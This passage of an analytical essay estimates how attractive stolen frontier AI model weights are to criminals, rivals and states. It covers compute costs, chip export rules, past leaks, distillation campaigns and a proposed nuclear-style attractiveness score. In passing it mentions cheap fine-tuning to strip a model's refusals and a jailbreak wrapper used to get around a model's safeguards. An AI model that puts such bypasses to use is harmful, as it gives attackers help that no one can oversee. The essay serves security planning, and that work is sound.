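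The number of chips depends on how many agents can share a server. With 50 agents on each eight-chip server, 10,000 agents would need 1,600 chips, and with 10 on each they would need 8,000. Renting that many B300s for 88 hours would cost between $1 million and $5 million. A large company or a state could pay this, but finding thousands of chips available at the same time might be harder than paying for them.

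Running a workforce of that size all year, on the same 1,600 to 8,000 chips, would cost roughly $100 million to $500 million. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions. Ord's argument holds up well here, because a thief who wanted a permanent research workforce could soon spend as much on running the model as the theft had saved.

As a barrier to a thief, computing power differs from the heat and radiation terms in the nuclear figure of merit. Those terms come from the material itself, whereas the computing power needed to use the same weights depends on what the thief wants to do. A thief needs little of it to carry out one intrusion but a great deal to run a research programme.

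### Training the model further

Further training to remove a model's refusals can cost less than $500 in computing power, according to the evaluation of Kimi K2.5. Keeping a stolen model competitive costs much more, and free models may overtake it within months if the thief doesn't train it further.

Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). At the B300 rental price, that would cost about $41 million. If the three extra weeks before the final release used all 4,000 chips, they would add about $14 million. Neither figure includes staff, data or failed experiments.

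Training a model also takes more memory than running it, because the chips have to store the changes to the weights and other intermediate results. A server that can run a model therefore usually can't train all of it. A thief with one or two servers could make small adjustments to the model, but would mostly have to use it as it was when stolen.

### Who has the chips?

Anyone who can rent a server can get enough hardware to run one copy of a model, though renting means putting the stolen weights on someone else's machine. Larger operations need access to thousands of advanced chips, which the United States is trying to restrict.

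Chinese AI companies had been getting round American export controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting this under a new rule. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments.

Under the rule, a company needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the details in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until 17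 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts as roughly 15,800 units. The threshold is about 760 H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips. Data centres that pool their resources over a network count as one.

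A customer could run 23 copies of Kimi K3, each on Hyperstack's 32-chip arrangement, and stay under the threshold. The rule therefore does little to stop someone using a stolen model for a few attacks. It matters much more for a project like the Navier–Stokes one, which would need at least 1,600 B300s by the estimate above, or for training on the scale of Mistral Large 4.

The rule tightens control of the chips a thief would need to use the weights at large scale, but it also formally removes the export control classification that the 2025 diffusion framework had created for closed weights.

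Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its training compute and gives priority to overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). People familiar with the company said Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. Z.ai is also behind schedule with GLM-5.5, a model of roughly three trillion weights. One source partly blamed better American safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could delay the release further.

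These delays suggest that restricting chips can slow a laboratory's own training, but the restrictions could also make theft more tempting. A laboratory with enough chips to run a leading model but too few to train one has a lot to gain from stolen weights, because someone else has already done the training. The rule may put more laboratories in that position by making large-scale training harder.

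## Who would want stolen weights, and what are they worth to each?

Stolen weights are worth most to states, and to companies with enough chips and engineers to run and improve a leading model. Criminals who want money would have trouble finding a buyer, and can already get most of the AI help they need from free models. A group that wants to cause mass harm could find a stolen model very valuable, but it is more likely to get a leaked copy than to steal one itself.

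### Two leaks and no confirmed theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights, and a year later, in December 2026, there still appears to be none. Leading AI companies have suffered other breaches, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. The lack of known cases is better evidence that criminals haven't stolen weights than that states haven't, because a criminal usually has to advertise stolen goods, while an intelligence service would want to keep the theft secret.

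Weights have leaked, but through people who had permission to use them. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the files from other users' computers. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept spreading, and volunteers soon got the smallest model running on a laptop. That July, Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for free under a licence that let most companies use it commercially.

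In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an older Mistral model. Mensch didn't demand its removal, and suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral. Less than three months later, Meta released a better model of the same size for free.

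Nobody needed to pay for either model, because the people who leaked them gave them away and every download created another source. Better free models were available within months. Meta's licence still had some effect after the leak, because it allowed only non-commercial research. A company that openly built a product on LLaMA would have risked a lawsuit, so it had a good reason to wait for Llama 2.

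### Criminals seeking ransom or resale

A criminal who steals weights can demand a ransom from the developer or try to sell them to someone else. The closest public example involves code instead of weights. In May 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP offered about 450 of Mistral's code repositories for $25,000. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the roughly 5 gigabytes of files included code for training, fine-tuning and delivering models.

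The group offered to destroy the files if Mistral paid. Otherwise, PixelMind AI's *TeamPCP Hackers Put 450 Mistral AI Repos and 5GB of Source Code* quoted it as "only selling to the best offer and limited to one person". It threatened to publish everything for free if no buyer appeared within a week. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) reported that Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems and user data were unaffected. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* cautioned that no public evidence confirmed the files were genuine.

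If they were, $25,000 was a very low price, since the computing for Mistral's next large model would have cost roughly $41 million at rental prices. The sellers may have wanted quick money, or known that the code was worth little. Anyone selling a digital file also has a resale problem.

Someone who sells stolen weights can keep a copy and sell it again, as can every buyer, whereas someone who sells a kilogram of plutonium no longer has it, and the buyer can't make more by copying it. Suppose five buyers would each pay up to $1 million for a stolen model. After the first sale, the first buyer can offer the second a copy for $500,000, at almost no cost. The thief has to match that price or lose the sale, and after the second sale there are three possible sellers. The price keeps falling towards the cost of copying the file. Buyers who expect this will wait, or pay only for getting the model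 a few weeks before others do.

TeamPCP's promise to sell to one person looks like an attempt to solve this problem. But the buyer could not check that the group had deleted its own copy, and the group could not stop the buyer from reselling. A developer that paid a ransom could not confirm deletion either. The thief also has to hurry, because free models may match the stolen one within months.

A thief could avoid the resale problem by keeping the weights and selling access to the model. That takes servers and steady customers, and both make the operation easier to trace. The thief would also have to compete with cheap access to the genuine product. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a grey market that resells American models for a fraction of the official price. The thief could charge more for a stolen model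 that doesn't refuse requests, but only to customers who need something that neither the resellers nor a free model provides.

Criminals who want AI for their own work have little reason to steal weights. Cybersecurity Help's *Cybercriminals weaponize jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that researchers at the security company Cato Networks found altered versions of Mistral's models and xAI's Grok on a criminal forum. The Grok version was a wrapper that used instructions to get around the model's safeguards, so its seller didn't need the weights. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found that several AI tools criminals advertised to one another were open source.

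Ordinary corporate data is probably a better target for extortion too. It already has dedicated markets, such as Leak Bazaar, which a criminal group announced in March 2026. Customer records also take up much less space than a frontier model, and their value doesn't depend on how good the latest free models are.

### Groups seeking a harmful capability

Resale value doesn't matter to a group planning a biological attack or a major act of sabotage. Stolen weights would give the group help that the developer could not monitor or cut off. The easiest alternative is an open-weight model with its refusals removed, so stolen weights would help more only if the group's plan includes a task that such a model can't do.

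A rented server may be enough to run the model for a few tasks, so the group's main difficulty would be stealing the weights. The leading developers intend their security to stop most attackers below the level of a state, and a group that could defeat it would already have unusual hacking skills. To carry out a biological attack, the group would still need materials, equipment and people who can do laboratory work.

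A leak would remove the first of these obstacles. If TeamPCP had held a frontier model and carried out its threat, anyone able to rent a server could have used the model. The difficulty of resale makes theft for profit less likely, but after a theft it makes free publication more likely, because a thief who can't sell the file loses little by giving it away.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likens the risks of stolen closed weights to those of open-weight models, except that stolen weights may have none of the mitigations. A developer can test a model before publishing it, as OpenAI did when it tried to make gpt-oss dangerous, and can withhold it if the results are bad. A thief may publish a model that its developer had decided was too dangerous to release. The price a criminal buyer would pay is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the theft could do. If everyone expects a model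 to leak, it might sell for almost nothing even though the leak could be disastrous.

### Commercial rivals

A rival company would gain a finished product without paying to develop it, though running the model for customers would take as many chips as it takes the original developer. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to hide weights in a chip's memory, warns that a competitor could serve a stolen model "at negligible marginal cost", but that is true only of copying the weights.

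Selling the stolen model openly would also be risky. The developer could compare its answers with the original's and look for watermarks like the one in the leaked Mistral model. A company with customers, investors and offices has a lot to lose from a trade-secret case. A small firm in a country that won't enforce a foreign judgment has less to lose, though it might have trouble selling abroad.

A cautious rival would use the weights in private. It could study the model's structure or train its own model on the stolen model's outputs, with no limit on the number of questions and no risk of the developer closing its account. The weights would also give it the exact probability of every possible next word, which is more informative than the text alone. The theft would be much harder to prove because the resulting model would have different weights.

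But the rival can get part of this benefit without stealing anything, by distilling the developer's public product. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner told a Senate committee in April that distillation is "not inherently nefarious" (Toner, 2026). She noted that Google distils its large Gemini models to make the cheaper Flash versions, and that academics routinely distil other companies' models for research. Distilling a competitor's product against its terms of use is more contentious, but it is still much less dangerous for a company than stealing the weights.

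### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from the models since at least late 2024. The table gives some of the details, and its last entry also draws on SecureWorld's account.

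| Company | Period | Some of the models distilled | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | since late 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Grok 4 | training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | since mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-5 | training Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | Claude Opus and Sonnet, GPT-5 | programming, customer service |
| MiniMax | late 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning and programming in M2 |
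| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | programming and agents in Step 4 |
| Z.ai | by mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | reasoning |

According to the agencies, distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' model development and makes it significantly faster and cheaper. The companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts and cloud providers, and used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around bans on Chinese customers. SecureWorld reports that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

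China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as having no factual or legal basis, and called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). It accused Washington of double standards, because American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance (The Next Web, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). None of the six companies responded to requests for comment (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

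The Chinese government's position has been unclear. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* points out that an earlier ministry statement, about Kimi K3, flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that the practice was widespread in both countries. The charge of double standards has some force, though. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that the American developers themselves face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers over their training data.

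The advisory has weaknesses too. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than state direction, and they presented no direct evidence even of awareness. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August of that year and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September. The 18 models listed for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, which anyone may download and train on.

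These errors make the model-by-model lists less reliable, but they don't undermine the general finding, which American developers had already supported with their own figures. According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary heavy user could easily match.

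### Does distillation make theft less tempting?

A company that can buy a rival's outputs at a discount and train on them, a method called distillation, has less reason to steal the weights. Distillation carries less legal risk, and the company can switch to a newer model later, whereas stolen weights remain the version that was taken. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in April that foreign companies were using distillation to release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, those companies would gain relatively little from theft.

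But the campaigns also show how much these companies want what the American models can do, because they involved opening thousands of fake accounts. Distillation currently meets part of that demand. The campaigns don't show that the same companies would steal weights if they could, because breaking a website's terms of use is very different from espionage.

Theft would become more tempting if distillation stopped working. The three agencies want developers to detect suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. A company that trained on altered answers might not discover the problem until its model performed badly. Anthropic expects its own precautions to make stolen weights more attractive by comparison. The added temptation to steal weights is not a good reason to allow distillation, but a developer that blocks it should probably protect its weights better at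 the same time.

A company cannot distill a model that is unavailable to customers, and even from a public model it copies only the abilities it thinks to ask about. It therefore has the fewest alternatives to theft when the model it wants is unreleased.

### States

Unlike other thieves, a state doesn't need to sell the weights, can keep them secret, and has little to fear from a lawsuit. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring from American intelligence agencies to prepare for such thieves, and the head of Strider, an intelligence company, says spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

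The most obvious benefit is time. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that stolen weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That estimate looks too high for China at present, since its best open models are roughly four to eight months behind the best public American ones. Stealing one of the American models would save a Chinese laboratory several months and the cost of a training run. The theft could save more if the model was unreleased, or if the laboratory lacked the chips to train an equivalent. A country with no leading laboratory might save years, but for most purposes it could download a Chinese model instead.

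Stolen weights also give a state insight into its rival. If the rival's army or government uses the model, the thief can search its own copy for inputs that make the model fail, without anyone noticing the attempts. A state that stole a strong hacking model could run it against its own networks and fix the flaws before the rival could exploit them. These uses need few chips, and they remain valuable even if the thief already has an equally good model.

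The third benefit is denying the rival its lead. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) argues that American developers justify racing ahead partly by saying a lead would give them time to slow down and make advanced AI safe. If China stole an AI system that could do AI research better than people, the lead would disappear just when the developers needed it. Harjas concludes that the United States should not let its laboratories advance the frontier until they are secure against states.

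For ordinary models, this effect would be temporary. The developer keeps improving its models after the theft, so the thief has to steal again or keep up on its own. But an automated researcher could help the thief make the next improvements. It would still need chips to run experiments and many copies of itself, so a country with far fewer chips would progress more slowly even with the same weights. That makes Harjas' scenario less certain, but a rival that was only somewhat slower might still leave the developers too little time for safety work.

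A state's cheapest alternative to theft is to let its companies distil foreign models and train their own, which costs the government almost nothing and carries little diplomatic risk. A failed theft attempt could bring sanctions or tighter chip controls. The state might accept that risk for a model it could not get otherwise, particularly one that had changed the balance in hacking or codebreaking.

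### Are training methods worth more than weights?

A state could also steal the methods that produced a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these "algorithmic insights", which include new model designs, ways of selecting data, and techniques for making a trained model more capable or cheaper to run. They contrast the immediate ability that stolen weights give a thief with the "generative advantage" of a method, which can improve one model after another.

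In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Someone who had stolen this technique before it was published would not have had a usable model, but they could have made every language model they trained afterwards much more useful.

Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold improvement per year. A laboratory whose methods were a year behind could therefore catch up and get about as much from 4,000 chips as it had previously got from 12,000. That could be worth more than a finished model to a country that American export controls prevent from buying the other 8,000. However, the threefold figure combines all the techniques researchers discovered in a year, so a single stolen technique would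 usually give a much smaller improvement.

Methods are also easier to carry away than terabytes of weights, because an employee could give away an important idea in a phone call. The experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Code may also be easier to reach than weights. According to Harjas, a security start-up called Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts in July, and the report Harjas links to says this gave Hacktron access to the company's internal code.

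But a method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A terrorist group could do nothing with a better training recipe, but it might be able to run a stolen model on a rented server. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a thief who lacks these resources could sell the method to someone better equipped. That could be even harder than selling weights, because a seller of weights can let the buyer question the model to prove they are genuine, while a buyer who has seen enough of a method to judge it may no longer need to pay.

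A method can also lose its value quickly if other researchers discover it independently or something better replaces it. Its value depends on the thief's abilities too, since engineers with only a written recipe may take months to make it work on different chips. Weights can partly fill such gaps because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, the weights reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

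For a state with strong laboratories and a long rivalry ahead, the methods are probably worth more than any one set of weights, especially if it is short of chips. Weights are worth more to a state that needs a particular ability soon, such as breaking into an enemy's networks during a crisis, because it could start using them within days. They are also worth more to a state with servers but no laboratory that can train a leading model.

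## What would an attractiveness score for weights look like, and where would it fail?

A score for model weights could compare what a thief would spend to use a stolen model with what the same thief would spend to get the same result some other way. The formula below is an original illustration with invented figures, not a measure that anyone uses:

S = log10[V/(F + R)]

- V is the cost, to a particular thief, of the cheapest other route to the same result.
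- F is the cost of adapting the stolen model to the thief's purpose.
- R is the cost of running it.

The other route might be to train a model, distil one, rent one or download a free one. V includes the cost of adapting and running that model. At S = 0 the other route costs the same as using the stolen model, so theft saves nothing. At S = 1 it costs ten times as much. The formula leaves out the cost of the theft because that depends on how well the owner guards the weights.

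The weapons laboratories' figure of merit has the same form. Since 1 − log10(x) equals log10(10/x), FOM1 is the logarithm of 10 divided by the sum of the terms for size, heat and radiation. F + R replaces that sum because both measure how hard the stolen thing is to use. The laboratories' numerator is always 10, but V depends on what other people are selling and giving away, and most of the score's problems come from V.

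### Five cases

| Thief | Model | V | F + R | Saving | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | Closed model that a free one matches | $100 million | $100 million | 0 | 0 |
| State laboratory | Current leading model | $1 billion | $100 million | $900 million | 1 |
| State laboratory | The same model, if distillation works | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million | 0.3 |
| State laboratory | Unreleased model | $10 billion | $100 million | $9.9 billion | 2 |
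| Criminal gang | Unreleased model | $2 million | $20 million | −$18 million | −1 |

When a free model matches the closed one, the closed model's weights score 0 for every thief. A thief would have to adapt and run either model, so V equals F + R.

The $1 billion figure for a current model is plausible, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a laboratory starting from behind would also pay for failed experiments. If the laboratory can distil the developer's public product, it can build an equivalent model for $200 million, and the score drops to 0.3 although the weights haven't changed. If the developer then blocks distillation, the score returns to 1.

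Nobody outside the developer can rent or distil the unreleased model, so the laboratory would have to repeat the research that produced it to get an equivalent without stealing it. The gang only wants money, and it could make the same amount from ordinary extortion with a free model, at a total cost of $2 million. Renting enough servers for the stolen model and rebuilding the software around it would cost $20 million, so the gang would be $18 million worse off even if the theft itself were free.

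The order of two models can also reverse when the thief changes. Suppose a developer keeps an older, smaller model that never refuses requests, and the gang could run it for $1 million instead of paying $2 million for an alternative. The older model scores 0.3 for the gang, well above the unreleased model, but the state laboratory would have little use for the older one. Similarly, weapons-grade plutonium scores higher than 93% enriched uranium on FOM1 but lower on FOM2.

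Bathke and colleagues recommended protecting each material according to its highest attractiveness for any of the threats. By that rule the unreleased model counts as a 2, and the gang's −1 doesn't affect its overall grade. The developer should still keep the separate scores, because it needs to know which thief its security has to stop.

### When money is the wrong measure

A ratio doesn't show the size of the saving. A model with V of $1 billion and F + R of $100 million scores 1, and so does a model with V of $10 million and F + R of $1 million. If stealing either one costs $50 million, the thief gains $850 million from the first theft and loses $41 million on the second. To find out whether a theft would be profitable, an analyst should subtract the costs, and use the logarithm only to compare models whose values differ by factors of ten or more.

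A group planning a biological attack poses a worse problem. If free models can't help with some step and the group can't hire anyone who could, it has no other route at any price, so V and S are both infinite. The analyst could cap V at the most the group could spend, but then a theft by a poor group would score low even if it might kill a great many people.

The reply is to grade consequence separately, as nuclear security planners do, and to put "no other route" in its own class at the top of the scale. That works, but the formula then contributes little when the thieves are the ones people worry about most.

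### How courts value stolen information

American courts already put prices on stolen information, and one of their methods is close to V. In trade-secret cases, a 2023 appeal ruling quoted by the law firm Kramer Levin defines "avoided costs" as the money that the owner had to spend on research and development and the thief saved.

That ruling shows how unsettled the method is. A trial court had found that Syntel misappropriated 104 trade secrets from another company, TriZetto, and awarded TriZetto about $285 million in avoided costs. The appeals court upheld the finding but threw out the award. Yoo (2026) explains in *Syntel v. TriZetto* that the judges thought the money would overcompensate TriZetto because an injunction had already stopped Syntel from using the secrets in future. Other appeals courts had upheld awards of this kind.

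The judges sent the case back for the trial court to consider, among other things, an award based on a reasonable royalty. According to Justia's *Syntel Sterling Best Shores Mauritius, Ltd., et al. v. The TriZetto Grp* (2023), that award was about $142 million, exactly half as much. A factor of two changes S by only 0.3, less than the other uncertainties in the score.

Avoided costs also start from what the owner spent, whereas V is what the thief would have to spend now. If a developer spent $1 billion on a model that a rival could reproduce today for $200 million, a figure taken from the developer's accounts would be five times too high for V. Officials might still use the accounts because they are much easier to check than a guess about a foreign laboratory's options, and the score would then overrate old models.

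Another method comes from the US sentencing guidelines, which, as quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, let a judge estimate the loss from a stolen trade secret by what it cost to develop or by how much value it lost through the crime. For weights, these two estimates could differ greatly. The developer might not lose any customers if a spy copies a model and keeps it secret, but a thief who publishes it could destroy most of its commercial value. Yoo notes that public disclosure ends a trade secret's legal protection even when a thief discloses it. The owner's loss is therefore a measure of consequence and can't be used to measure attractiveness.

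### Copies instead of kilograms

The Department of Energy's table needs a quantity for each material because a few grams of plutonium won't make a bomb. Weights have no equivalent threshold, because one complete copy gives the thief everything, and a second adds nothing when the thief can duplicate the first. King and colleagues proposed a quantity factor that rises smoothly around 8 kilograms of plutonium. For weights, that factor would become a single step, from almost nothing for part of the file to full value for all of it.

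Spreading the asset out also has opposite effects for plutonium and weights. A site that divides 6 kilograms of plutonium metal among four well-separated buildings has 1.5 kilograms in each, and may be able to protect each building as Category II. A developer that puts a full copy of its weights on each of four clusters has four targets, each worth as much as the original.

Stolen weights also can't be recovered the way a drum of plutonium can, because police who seize a server can't tell whether the thief has another copy. So the lighter requirements that American regulators once considered for diluted plutonium, which relied on detecting a thief and recovering the material, wouldn't make sense for weights. A thief who published a leading model would also immediately end the lag between closed and open models, which AISI describes as time for defenders to prepare before everyone has the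 same hacking abilities.

None of this prevents a ranking, since the owner has to choose what to guard before any theft. But it does mean that security for a highly ranked model has to aim to prevent theft.

Quantity also matters for weights, because computing power limits how much a thief can do with a single copy. Chips are countable and hard to hide in large numbers, and a government can seize them. A table for weights could therefore count the thief's chips where the nuclear table counts kilograms, although the kilograms measure what the owner holds, not what the thief has.

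Time can also act as a kind of quantity. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme to increase the time needed to copy weights covertly from minutes or hours to days or years. Part of a file is nearly useless for running the model, so the thief has to wait for the rest, and a model that took a year to smuggle out would probably be worse than freely available models by then. But the delay comes from the owner's precautions, so it counts as protection and shouldn't lower the model's score.

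### Abilities that grow after training

An attractiveness score for weights could become outdated when somebody finds a better way to use an existing model, and no calculation can predict when that will happen. Changes in nuclear material are easier to predict. The critical mass of plutonium-239 is the same now as it was in 1945, and physicists can calculate how mixtures change with age. For example, Bathke and colleagues found that plutonium mixed with heavier elements becomes more attractive in storage because its curium, a strong source of heat, decays away. Half of the curium-242 decays in 163 days and half of the curium-244 in 18 years.

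A model's measured capability can rise just because it is given more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested the same models with different token limits. At 2.5 million tokens per task, the leading models could reliably finish hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. At 50 million tokens, that rose to about 14 hours, so an evaluator who stopped at the lower limit would have underrated the task length they could handle by a factor of seven. Around 8% of the tasks required at least 10 million tokens, and no model completed the simulated network The Last Ones with less than 30 million.

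Better software around a model has a similar effect. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that developers apply after training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser or having it produce several answers and pick the best. They calculated that most of the techniques improved a model as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These techniques are old now, but if V consisted entirely of training compute, a new one worth a factor of five would immediately add 0.7 to a model's score, and one worth a factor of 20 would add 1.3.

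A test result therefore means little without a description of the test. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about a model is only a claim about one test setup if it omits how the testers got the model to perform. It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which changing the setup affected results on some tasks much more than switching to another version of the model.

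New tools also help the free models, which partly offsets any rise in V. But AISI found that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones. When one recent model's budget grew twentyfold, it went from tasks of about 40 minutes to tasks of about 4 hours, and the gap between it and older models widened. If free models resemble the older closed ones in this respect, better tools and bigger budgets will tend to raise V.

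A more practical reply is to keep raising the budget until results stop improving, as AISI now tries to do. On HealthBench, a test of medical questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget, so evaluators can find the ceiling for some abilities. Where they can't, they could treat the result as a minimum and add a safety margin. A margin of 0.7 would cover one fivefold improvement.

The dependence on budget is also a problem for the formula itself, which treats V and R as separate numbers. A thief who spends more on running the model gets a better result, and the cheapest other route to that result costs more. Ord noticed the same difficulty with laws that use training compute to identify dangerous models. A model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 10^27 if someone used 10,000 times as much compute to run it. An analyst can get around this by fixing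 a budget for each kind of thief, perhaps one server for a month for a gang and several thousand chips for a state, and scoring the model only at that budget.

### A reference point that moves

The laboratories tied the figure of merit to fixed thresholds, such as 20% enrichment and 80% plutonium-238. For weights, the natural reference point is the best freely available model, which changes every few months.

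That reference point is also hard to locate exactly. On Epoch AI's general index, the best closed models led the best open ones by an average of 8 points from January to May 2026, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But the scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, one of the stronger open models, scored 151.6 (confidence interval about 148 to 159), and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 (about 155 to 166), so the intervals overlap. The analyst also still has to convert index points into dollars. AISI says its hacking tests probably underrate open models slightly, which would make V look higher than it is.

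V falls even if nobody releases a better free model. Of the $1 billion in the example, $900 million is for getting a model and $100 million is for adapting and running it. Ord estimated that training costs fall fourfold each year. At that rate, the $900 million becomes $225 million after one year, so V is $325 million and the score drops from 1 to about 0.5. After two years, V is about $156 million and the score is 0.2. A free model that caught up would take the score to 0 immediately, and recent lags suggest that one would catch up in months.

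The nuclear reference points can change too, as when the laboratories raised the one for radiation. But that was a single correction, and nobody expects the 20% enrichment threshold to change within months.

Developers could fix the reference point, as OpenAI does with its 2021 baseline. That would keep scores stable, but the scores wouldn't show what a thief would gain today, because the thief could already use the free models available now.

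It is better to date every score and recalculate it whenever a strong open model appears. Each such release makes the weights less attractive to steal, so an out-of-date score will usually be too high. That wastes some money on security but doesn't expose anything valuable. However, improvements in how people use the model make its weights more attractive, so a developer can't assume that an old score is always cautious.

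### Who could check the score?

The weapons experts who reviewed the figure of merit could compare it with what they knew about building weapons. There is no comparable body of knowledge about stolen weights, because nobody has publicly confirmed a theft.

Analysts of nuclear proliferation have had a similar problem. The National Research Council's *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013) examined methods that score how well a fuel cycle resists misuse by the state that owns it. These methods combine experts' ratings of many features, such as technical difficulty and the chance of detection, into an overall result. The Council warned that this may give "the impression of objectivity" while hiding how much the result depends on the experts. It found that analysts often collected or documented the expert opinions badly and didn't work out how uncertain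 the results were. Better data were hard to get because few countries have tried to build nuclear weapons and those that did worked in secret.

A score for weights would be open to the same criticism. If experts agree only that V for the current model is between $500 million and $5 billion, and that F + R is between $50 million and $500 million, S could be anywhere from 0, where theft saves nothing, to 2, the score of the unreleased model. These ranges are not wide for guesses about a foreign laboratory.

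Different groups also hold different parts of the knowledge needed to narrow these ranges. A developer's engineers know what it takes to run and adapt their model. Government institutes such as AISI can compare it with free models. Intelligence agencies have the best idea of which thieves are active and how much computing power they have, but might not want to tell a company. A credible score would probably need a panel drawn from all of these groups, and its members would have to be independent of whoever pays for the security.

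Such a panel could test parts of the score without waiting for a theft. A developer could measure F and R by giving a team the weights and a fixed budget, but none of the developer's internal software, and recording how far the team gets. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous was such an experiment, although its researchers had far better support than a thief would.

The panel can check V in hindsight. When a rival or an open model reaches the same level, the panel can compare the date, and the cost where it is known, with what it predicted. After a few years, it would know whether its estimates ran high or low. It still wouldn't know whether real thieves choose their targets by cost, and a state that wants to deny a rival its lead may well choose them for other reasons.

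### Would a published ranking guide thieves?

Thieves would learn very little from a ranking of released models, because companies advertise their best models and anyone can look up benchmark scores and prices. But publishing a score of 2 for an unreleased model would reveal to every intelligence service that the model exists, that it is far ahead of the public ones, and which company has it.

Publishing the method without the individual grades would avoid most of this. The Department of Energy's table is public, but it doesn't reveal what any particular building contains. Developers could likewise publish their criteria and give the grades of unreleased models only to a regulator. Some information would still leak, because employees would notice which model had moved to the isolated cluster.

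Outsiders can't object to a secret grade, and a developer saves money when its model gets a low one, as a nuclear licensee does when its material counts as dilute. The National Research Council advised officials to rely on information available to everyone whenever possible, and always to state their assumptions and limits. A regulator could follow some of this advice by publishing each grade, with the reasoning behind it, once free models have overtaken the model in question. The grade would no longer help a thief by then, but outsiders could check whether the developer had been underrating its models.

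### Levels in place of a number

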